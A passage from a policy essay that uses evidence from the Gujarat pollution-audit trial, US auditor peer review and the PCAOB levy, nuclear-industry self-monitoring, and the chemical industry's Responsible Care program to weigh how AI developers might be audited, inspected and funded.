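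The reforms also didn't get more factories to submit an audit. In each group, between 26 and 36 percent of factories filed nothing in a given year. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, and others preferred to risk a penalty.

### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the combination works, but much weaker evidence about any single change.

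Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed one. The improvement therefore didn't come from recruiting more honest firms, or from extra income making firms more careful in general.

Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the reform. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group fell throughout the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy bonuses began. But the researchers also recruited and assigned auditors afresh at that time, so the bonuses may not explain the whole increase. At factories under the old system, auditors became more accurate once engineers had recently re-checked one of their clients, which suggests that even an unexpected check makes auditors more careful.

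Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. An auditor who faces no re-checks can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client. Re-checks do less good if factories choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. The Gujarat results would therefore be weak evidence about how well it would work for a government to add re-checks but let AI developers keep choosing and paying their auditors.

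The researchers raised the money for the central pool rather than collecting it through a levy. The trial therefore shows the benefit of separating the auditor's pay from the client, but not whether factories would have resisted a compulsory charge. The trial also had a willing regulator, which approved the changes under study and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Duflo and colleagues add that two years may be too short to see whether the re-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

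### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

The same team also tested more frequent visits by the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which the regulator roughly doubled inspections at a random group of factories. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, each factory in the group was sure of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The regulator couldn't choose which factories in the group got the extra visits.

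Compliance rose only slightly, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the team's simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator achieved this despite having poor information about pollution, so better monitoring data would have helped further.

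Random checks worked well on the auditors, however, because false reports were so common under the old audit system that a random re-check had a good chance of exposing one. The extra factory inspections mostly went to plants that the regulator had little reason to suspect. An AI overseer that expects most developers to comply should therefore use tips, incident reports and odd results to decide where to inspect. It should probably still make some inspections at random, because a developer that knows what arouses suspicion can avoid arousing it. If targeted inspections are on average three times as effective as random ones, making a fifth of all inspections random would reduce their total effect by about 13 percent.

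### Who pays, and who has visited before

Neither trial isolates the effect of who pays the auditor. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) come closer in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, which uses 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A single large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009 for brands that bought from the factories. The brands nearly always chose which factories to audit, but sometimes the brand paid and sometimes the factory or its agent did.

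Audits found 6.5 violations on average. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, auditors reported about 8 percent fewer violations than when the brand paid. They reported 4 percent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams reported roughly one more violation for every seven training courses their best-trained member had taken. All-male teams reported 5 to 7 percent fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams.

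Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain these results. But the payers and audit teams weren't randomly assigned. Nobody repeated the audits to establish how many violations there really were, so a team that reports more violations may be more observant or just fussier.

The 8 percent effect is much smaller than the 80 percent fall in false reports in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that changing only who pays achieves less than the Gujarat package did. In the supply-chain audits, the brand usually decided whom to audit, and the auditing company had a worldwide business to protect. A Gujarati factory could choose its auditor, bargain over the fee and expect a favourable report in return.

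The small effect of familiarity on strictness is relevant to Amodei's proposal to give evaluators desks inside AI companies. An evaluator who stays for years will understand the developer's systems far better than a newcomer, and that could easily outweigh a 4 percent loss of strictness. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The familiarity effect in the supply-chain data concerns individual auditors, so an overseer could keep the same evaluation organisation at a developer while rotating some of its staff.

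### Applying this to AI audits

Taking the choice of auditor away from developers should carry over best to AI, because the temptation to hire a lenient auditor doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. But far fewer organisations could competently evaluate a frontier model than the 42 audit firms that took part in the first year of the Gujarat trial. A random draw from three or four evaluators would soon send the same one back to the same developer, though it would still stop the developer from dismissing an evaluator it disliked.

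Paying auditors from a central pool should also work for AI evaluations, provided the fee covers the cost of the work. In Gujarat, the low price of an audit was a warning that auditors weren't taking proper measurements. An AI overseer could look for the same sign by comparing the price of an evaluation with the cost of the staff time and computing power it would need.

Re-checks would have to be more frequent. Suppose an auditor files five false reports in a year, and each has a 20 percent chance of a re-check that would expose it. The chance of catching the auditor at least once is

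1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

An AI auditor with only a couple of clients might file two false reports, and the chance that the overseer re-checks at least one of them would then be 36 percent. To get that chance back to 67 percent, the overseer would have to re-check about 43 percent of reports. With so few reports, the overseer also couldn't do what the researchers did in Gujarat, which was to spot fraud from a suspicious cluster of results just below a limit.

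The hardest part is deciding what counts as an accurate report. Two engineers who sample the same wastewater pipe in the same fortnight should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them is careless or lying. Parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way, because a second evaluator can run the same questions on the same saved version of a model, or check the logs to see whether a promised test took place.

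But two honest and competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and there is no agreed answer to check them against. If an overseer paid bonuses for matching the re-checker on such questions, auditors would learn to predict the re-checker's opinion instead of giving their own. The overseer should reserve those bonuses for results someone can reproduce, and ask auditors to give reasons for their other conclusions.

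## American company auditors: from peer review to a levy-funded inspector

Auditors check the accounts of companies listed on the stock market so that investors can rely on them. For about 25 years, American audit firms also checked each other. In 2002 Congress gave that job to a new inspector funded by its own compulsory levy.

Audit firms have a free-rider problem much like that of AI developers. The company under audit pays the auditor and may prefer a lenient one, but a big accounting scandal makes investors distrust every firm's audits, including the careful ones. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) point out in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that no single auditor bears all the harm from that distrust, so each may spend less on quality than would be best for the market.

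### How audit firms reviewed each other

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, set up a peer review program in the late 1970s after a series of accounting scandals. Firms that audited listed companies had to join and undergo a review every three years. According to *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005), the firm under review usually picked another audit firm to review it, but could instead ask the Institute or an association of firms to put together a team. Two firms could not review each other.

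The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of files from past audits to judge the firm's quality control, including whether its staff were independent of clients and properly trained, and whether the firm checked its own work. They didn't redo any audits. The professional body then published their opinion. Hilary and Lennox collected 1,001 opinions from 1997 to 2003 and counted how many listed clients each firm gained or lost over the following year.

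| Opinion | What the reviewers found | Number | Average change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified | Serious weaknesses | 34 | −6.8% (with adverse) |
| Adverse | Very serious weaknesses | 7 | −6.8% (with modified) |

Critics called the system "you scratch my back, I'll scratch yours", and only 4 percent of firms got one of the two worst opinions. But clients treated the opinions as informative. They changed auditors after the professional body published an opinion, not in the year before, and they reacted to weaknesses they couldn't have noticed themselves. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients whose accounts the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, had found misleading.

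Hilary and Lennox found that firms gave worse opinions to competitors, meaning firms within 50 miles or, for the big national firms, each other. This is encouraging for peer monitoring, but a firm could choose a reviewer that wasn't a competitor, or replace a strict one. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that 18 of the 26 firms that received a modified or adverse opinion (69 percent) then changed reviewers, compared with 32 percent of other firms.

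The peer review program rarely punished auditors, so the main penalty for a bad review was losing clients. That worked to some extent because companies with reputable auditors can raise money more cheaply. An AI developer's customers would probably gain less by leaving over a bad safety review.

The typical firm in Hilary and Lennox's data also had only 25 staff and one listed client. Only seven were national firms, and the sample leaves out Arthur Andersen, whose review came out as the scandal over its client Enron was breaking. So the evidence that peer review worked comes mostly from small firms, while frontier AI developers are much more like the five giants that dominated auditing.

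### Deloitte passes Andersen

Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. Deloitte was reviewing Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, at the time, as it had in 1998, when it reported no problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, Deloitte examined 240 audits and added checks because of Enron, while the profession's oversight body sent three or four staff to watch. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's paperwork and its communication with clients' audit committees, but Deloitte still gave the firm an unmodified opinion.

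Andersen soon admitted shredding documents about Enron. By March 2002 it was under indictment, and the SEC was issuing emergency rules for Andersen's clients in *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002).

Even a strict reviewer could have missed the problem, though Deloitte may also have been lenient. If 240 audits were a tenth of Andersen's total, a random sample of that size would have had a 10 percent chance of including any particular one. The professional body also barred reviewers from testing audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, which may have ruled out Enron's by then. A review of general quality control can be accurate about a firm's average work and still miss the one failure that destroys the firm. An AI safety review has the same weakness if it covers a developer's procedures but not its most dangerous model.

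The SEC's oversight of peer review also failed. According to a Wall Street Journal article summarised by CNN/Money (2002), SEC staff wrote a report finding that peer reviews of the five largest firms often contained major mistakes, but the agency dropped the report after a new chairman took over in August 2001.

The profession also paid for the body that supervised the reviews, the Public Oversight Board. The fee was voluntary, which gave the accountants leverage over the board. Lennox and Pittman note that the accountants' institute used it, withdrawing its funding after a dispute over the board's authority. The board later received a new charter with initial funding of $5.2 million, but its members voted in January 2002 to shut it down, as the Public Oversight Board (2002) recorded in its last annual report.

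### A new inspector and its levy

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It is formally a private body, but the SEC appoints its members and must approve its rules and budget. The act provides for a "reasonable annual accounting support fee", which cannot exceed the board's recoverable expenses (SEC, 2024).

The auditors' clients, not the auditors, pay this levy, in proportion to their stock market value. For 2026 the levy is $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). A company worth 1 percent of the total market would owe about $2.8 million. Unlike voluntary punishment funds, the levy has a penalty for non-payers, because the board's rules forbid auditors to sign a clean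 opinion for a company whose payment is overdue.

Thousands of companies pay the audit levy, so losing a few would hardly reduce its revenue. A levy on six AI developers would be more fragile. A closer copy of the audit levy would charge the businesses that buy AI services, though they might resent paying for safety work that mostly benefits others.

| | Peer review | Oversight board |
|---|---|---|
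| Who inspects | Usually another audit firm | The board's own staff |
| Who pays | The profession | Auditors' clients, through the levy |
| Who chooses the inspector | Usually the firm under review | The board |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, every three years for others |
| What the public learns | Weaknesses in audits and in quality control, and an overall opinion | Serious flaws in individual audits, with no overall opinion |
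| Who punishes | Mostly clients, by leaving | The board, under SEC supervision |

Lennox and Pittman calculate that inspectors spend a median of four days at a small firm and five months at a large one. If inspectors find a seriously flawed audit, the firm must do the missing work and change how it carries out later audits. The public report describes the flaw but doesn't name the client. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if it fixes the problems within 12 months.

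The inspectors no longer work for audit firms, although in the early years they averaged 12 years' experience in the profession. Peer reviewers, by contrast, were practising partners and managers with current knowledge of the work. Some academics therefore argued that the new system traded expertise for independence, which is also the main worry about outside inspectors of AI developers.

Under the original act, the board could fine a firm up to $15 million for each intentional violation, or bar it from auditing listed companies. It has been slow to punish the largest firms. It first sanctioned one of the Big Four, the four large firms left after Andersen's collapse, in December 2007, when it fined Deloitte $1 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *What the U.K. Can Learn from the U.S. Experience with Audit Reform* that inspectors found a large share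 of audits defective year after year. The group knew of no enforcement action against KPMG over problems at two of its biggest clients, General Electric and Wells Fargo.

Barring one of the Big Four is hardly a credible threat, because the other three would struggle to take on its clients. An overseer of frontier AI could face a similar problem if governments and businesses came to depend on one developer's models. It would need penalties between a modest fine and a ban, such as suspending a single model.

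### Whether audits got better

The new system drove many weak firms out. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the act. These firms had worse reviews and inspections than the small firms that stayed, and had more often avoided peer review or broken the board's rules. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive, which DeFond and Lennox take as a sign of stricter work. However, judged by how often clients later had to correct their accounts, the firms that left look no worse than those that stayed.

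These exits probably happened because weak firms could no longer pick a friendly reviewer, as they could under peer review, and not because of funding. This would matter less for frontier AI, since an industry with half a dozen leaders doesn't have hundreds of marginal firms to drive out.

Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect local auditors that had clients on American stock exchanges. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality* (Lamoreaux 2016) uses these refusals to compare auditors the board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that clients might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. These differences appeared whether or not the country had its own audit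 regulator.

Lamoreaux's comparison comes closest to separating the effect of legal power from the effect of money. The board had the same levy and staff in both groups of countries, but its inspectors were allowed into only one. Countries that kept them out may have differed in other ways too, but the similar starting points make that a less likely explanation. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that after their first inspection, foreign auditors also improved their work for clients with no American listing, whose audits the board does not oversee.

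Gipper and colleagues asked whether investors trusted company accounts more. The more investors trust reported profits, the more an unexpectedly good or bad figure should move the share price. They measured price changes over the three days around each earnings announcement and compared them with how far profits differed from analysts' forecasts.

The board inspected the largest auditors first, so Gipper and colleagues compared their clients with foreign companies on American exchanges whose auditors had not yet been inspected. The first inspections of smaller auditors were spread over three years, so they compared clients of the firms inspected early with clients of those inspected later. Investors' response to earnings news rose in both comparisons, by almost 20 percent among the large auditors' clients. An earnings surprise that used to move a share price by 1 percent would then move it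 by nearly 1.2 percent.

Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, including new rules on companies' internal controls, came into force around the same time and might partly explain the effect. But the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from one of the main internal-control rules, and it wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the board, though the board did not fund the study. The researchers measured the new system as a whole, so their results can't separate the effect of inspections from that of larger penalties or secure funding. They also didn't weigh benefits against costs.

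### What the public stopped learning

Clients learned less from the board's reports than they had from peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman compared 545 of the board's inspection reports, issued up to 2007, with 1,982 peer reviews. Audit firms did not lose significantly more clients after a bad inspection report than after a good one. Among firms with a spotless report, 21 percent gained clients on balance and 11 percent lost them, compared with 20 and 12 percent of firms whose report found one serious flaw.

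Peer review continued after 2003, but only for audits of private companies, and listed companies then took less notice of it. Firms with bad reviews were the most likely to drop out of the program. The levy-funded board apparently used the old peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer review, 12 percent had received one of the two worst opinions, compared with 3 percent in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007.

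Lennox and Pittman attribute the loss of information to the board's public reports, which leave out quality-control problems and an overall grade. Later work suggests that the smallest firms are an exception. Brian Daugherty, an accounting researcher, told Compliance Week that firms with perhaps a single listed client generally lose it after a bad report. A research review published by the LSE concludes that peer review and the board's inspections each improved audits, but that investors and audit committees don't seem to find either kind of report helpful.

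Congress wrote the secrecy into the act, so a levy-funded overseer need not copy it. The secrecy does give firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, and all of the Big Four had quality-control problems to fix after their first inspections. An AI overseer would have another reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on a developer's security could help attackers. It could withhold the details but publish an overall grade, which is part of what audit clients appear to have used.

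### The leak to KPMG

An inspector who checks a sample of a firm's work needs to keep the sample secret. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The lists came from board employees who had moved to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG staff then reviewed those audits again before the inspectors arrived. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and cheating on internal training exams.

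If a firm carries out 1,000 audits and learns which 50 the inspectors plan to examine, it can perfect those 50 and neglect the other 950, and its published results will improve. An AI developer that learned an overseer's test questions in advance could similarly improve its results by preparing only for those questions.

The leak is also evidence that inspections mattered to the firms, because people at KPMG broke the law to get better reports, even though clients may have paid little attention to them. Secure funding did not prevent the leak. *Reforms of the Auditing Profession* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) cites the case as an example of the revolving door, in which regulators join from the biggest firms and later return to them. An AI overseer would recruit from a handful of developers and lose staff to the same ones, so it should probably make inspectors wait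 before joining a company they have inspected. It should also choose its samples late and tell few people. Even then it would depend partly on whistleblowers, since the KPMG scheme came to light after someone inside the firm reported it.

### A levy that the government can cut

The levy protects the board from the auditors but not from the government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the board for 12 years. A 2010 Supreme Court ruling allows the SEC to dismiss board members without giving a reason. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of Ernst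 & Young, one of the Big Four.

In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million for the board, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the levy by 18.4 percent. It also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and other members' pay by 42 percent, according to CFO Dive. SEC Chair Paul Atkins said the levy "functions as a tax" (quoted in King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). Kara Stein, one of the members the SEC replaced, had argued that salaries comparable to the private sector's were essential for regulating a complex profession (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*).

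Thomas claims that a levy on AI developers would allow higher pay and free the overseer from yearly appropriations. The board formally had both advantages, but an agency that approves its budget every year can take them away almost as easily as a legislature can. A law that fixed the levy for several years at a time would better protect an AI overseer, but it would also make a wasteful or overbearing one harder to restrain.

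The board has since proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was planning to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It still inspects and punishes firms, and in November it reorganised its enforcement division into five units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

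The latest inspection results make it hard to tell how well the board is doing its job. Inspectors found serious flaws in 26 percent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2025. Kramer calculates that the overall drop from 2024 to 2025 had a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected, which the act allows them to do in private, but he admits this is speculation. The firms may instead have improved their audits.

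The published rate can't show whether audits improved or the reports left out more of the flawed ones. Suppose the 2024 reports included 80 percent of the flawed audits among those inspected. The published rate of 20 percent would then mean that 25 percent of inspected audits were flawed. The drop to 8 percent could mean that the true share fell to 10 percent and the reports still included 80 percent of flawed audits. It could also mean that the true share stayed at 25 percent and the reports included only 32 percent of them.

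In the Gujarat trial, researchers could tell honest auditors from lenient ones because independent engineers repeated some of their readings. Repeating a random sample of the board's inspections would help detect leniency there too, as would comparing its inspectors' draft findings with the final reports. Those drafts are confidential, but Kramer notes that the firms may show them to their clients' audit committees and that Congress could probably demand them. A law creating an AI overseer could require it to keep its draft and final reports and give an outside reviewer access to both from the start.

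## Nuclear plants and chemical firms that monitored one another

Audit firms could usually pick their own reviewers. The owners of American nuclear plants set up stricter peer monitoring, in which a shared institute decides when to inspect and grades what it finds. Chemical companies started a much looser program about a decade later. The nuclear institute has the better reputation, but there is stronger evidence about the chemical program's effects, because researchers could compare its members with companies that stayed out.

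### Why one accident threatened every owner

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In response, the utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit funded by their membership dues. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practices were before the accident, and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards.

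The book's title refers to the owners' predicament after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw the same problem in offshore drilling. It wrote that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

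Firms are more willing to pay for enforcement when an accident at one would hurt them all. In the five-developer example, an honest developer wouldn't pay 5 units alone to stop a cheater, because it would end with 15 instead of 16. But the cheating might also cause an accident that wipes out everyone's earnings. If the chance of that is more than one in sixteen, or about 6 percent, doing nothing leaves the developer with less than 15 on average, so it should pay even if nobody helps.

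### Inspection by people from other plants

By the time of the oil spill commission, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors every two years. Twenty-six utilities operated them at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO's teams combine its own staff with "peer evaluators" on loan from other plants. They watch people at work, compare what they see with earlier visits, and present their findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also gives each plant a confidential grade, where 5 is the worst.

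INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, so its power comes from sharing its evaluations with people whose opinion the utility cares about, including the insurer. From November 1984, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of its insurance, to let INPO send the insurer every evaluation of the company's reactors. The insurer is a mutual, owned by the utilities it covers, which share its losses. It can charge more for a badly run plant or refuse to cover it, so a poor grade from INPO can cost a utility money even if the grade is confidential.

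### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that became INPO's best-known failure case. Austin, the company's president, forwarded to the government a long letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, describing what had happened (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and told the company's top executives that managers showed a "pervasive unwillingness" to confront poor work. A year later, they gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive about his managers' defensiveness, sent a team back to check on progress, and met the top two executives privately after operators mishandled the control rods. In October 1986, INPO inspected again and improved the grade to 4.

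Five months later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, had tipped off the NRC after complaining to the company's managers without success. INPO didn't learn how bad things had been until December 1987, when Pate insisted on seeing the company's records of staff interviews. Witnesses described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

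In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's directors, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that shift workers and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January with a note saying it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The NRC (1988) later imposed its largest fine yet on a utility. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, had also asked the commission to penalise the operators themselves.

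Peach Bottom is weaker evidence that peer pressure works than people often claim. INPO noticed the decline 27 months before the shutdown but could not get the company to fix it. It then raised the plant's grade while operators were sleeping on shift. Its letter reached the NRC more than nine months after the shutdown, so INPO didn't prompt the shutdown. The letter may have helped remove the executives responsible, though the NRC had already rejected the company's attempt to blame everything on the operators. Pate also had an interest in showing that INPO had given plenty of warning.

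### The regulator that licensees pay for

The NRC licenses reactors and can fine their owners or order a shutdown. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because utilities knew it might step in if they ignored INPO. INPO can more easily than the NRC send evaluators who run similar plants themselves and demand better management than the law requires. The oil spill commission doubted that any government body could match an industry's own expertise.

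The two bodies can also make conflicting demands on a company. After the shutdown, Philadelphia Electric planned several new groups to check on its plant managers, apparently to satisfy the NRC. Pate thought there were too many, and pointed out that the operators had resented the General Electric engineers. Those engineers had, however, exposed the problem. Pate also warned that the new groups would weaken the managers' own responsibility for safety. An AI overseer that demanded ever more internal review committees could likewise leave nobody clearly in charge.

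The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its income from fees that work much like a levy. It must recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget for the 2026 fiscal year, or 84 percent, from the companies and institutions it regulates, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). About $188 million comes from charges for specific work, such as inspections and licence reviews, which it bills at $337 an hour. The other $631 million comes from annual fees on licence holders. Taxpayers pay for work that the law excludes from the fees, such as some international activities and preparation for new kinds of reactor.

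The annual fees make up whatever the hourly charges don't cover, which protects the budget when a licensee leaves. An AI levy could work the same way. If six developers paid equal shares and one went bankrupt, the other five would each pay 20 percent more and the overseer would keep its full budget. The five would object, and the levy could become unaffordable if several developers failed together.

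Like the audit board's levy, however, these fees don't protect the NRC from the government. Congress still sets its total budget, and in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to put fixed caps on its review fees to enforce deadlines. The agency expects to have about 121 fewer staff working directly on its mission in 2026, mostly because of resignation programs. The hourly rate it charges licensees rose by 6 percent because it has fewer people to spread its overheads across. A cap on review fees would be especially risky for an AI overseer, since the models that take longest to evaluate may be the ones that most need evaluation.

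### Davis-Besse

Neither the NRC nor the industry's own monitoring caught a dangerous fault at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Reactor coolant, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. In March 2002, workers repairing the cracks discovered that the acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner held back the pressure, and it was not designed to do so. The workers found the hole by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

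The warning signs included filters clogged with acid and rust, and deposits on the air coolers and the lid itself. The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable, as *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* explains. The task force blamed the plant, the NRC and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience elsewhere. INPO exists partly to spread such lessons. In 1986, Pate had criticised Peach Bottom for not training its operators on similar errors at other plants.

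The NRC had also been lenient. It considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection of the nozzles but dropped the order, according to *Davis-Besse* (2003) by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group. The group says that senior officials overruled their staff's safety concerns. The power to close a plant deters little if the regulator is reluctant to use it.

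Davis-Besse also shows that a second overseer adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the first. If each overseer misses a fifth of serious faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of those faults will get past both. That share rises to close to 20 percent if both tend to accept the company's explanation for a clogged filter.

### Responsible Care: peer pressure without penalties

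Chemical companies also shared a reputation problem. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

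The practices were vague. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but chose their own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress and sent the result to the association. The association relied on embarrassment at meetings of executives, much as INPO did, but unlike INPO it had no inspectors to check the grades and no regulator to enforce the practices. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association never expelled a member for falling short.

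King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could weight each plant's emissions by toxicity and compare them with those of similar plants of the same size. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically reliable, partly because few firms had switched. Neither method showed any benefit from membership.

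The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully advertise great progress. But non-members began improving faster after the program started, while members didn't. King and Lenox suggest that membership shielded dirty companies from pressure because outsiders couldn't tell careful members from careless ones. Campaigners may have turned their attention to non-members instead.

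The firms that joined might have been those that found it hardest to reduce pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. If local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey persuades the company to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Any later change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is then more likely to be due to the program. Their final estimates, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled between three and four years of progress. The method assumes that plants of the same company don't share cleaner technology, which is debatable, but the study is still the best evidence that the program did harm.

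The same researchers found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

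A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Advice from peers is enough when a company already wants the result. AI developers already want to protect their own model weights from theft, so they might gain a lot from teaching each other how to do it. The evidence from chemical firms gives much less reason to expect advice and embarrassment to persuade a developer to delay a profitable model.

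### Adding outside certification

In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by other companies to make the program more credible. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that these reviews covered management systems and did not check whether a plant was breaking the law. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that when a campaign group asked members in 1998 for information that the program required them to share, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide it.

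From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditing firm and renew it every three years. King and Lenox had hoped that outside checks would finally make the program work. King also argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance.

The published version of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), compares members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These averages can't rule out a small benefit, or a larger one at some plants.

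The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not that it had reached any particular level of pollution. Auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution itself. Responsible Care certification may also have had little left to add because, by 2002, the law required 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. An AI audit that confirms only that a developer has a safety process could easily reveal as little about actual safety as Responsible Care certification did about pollution.

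### How AI developers compare

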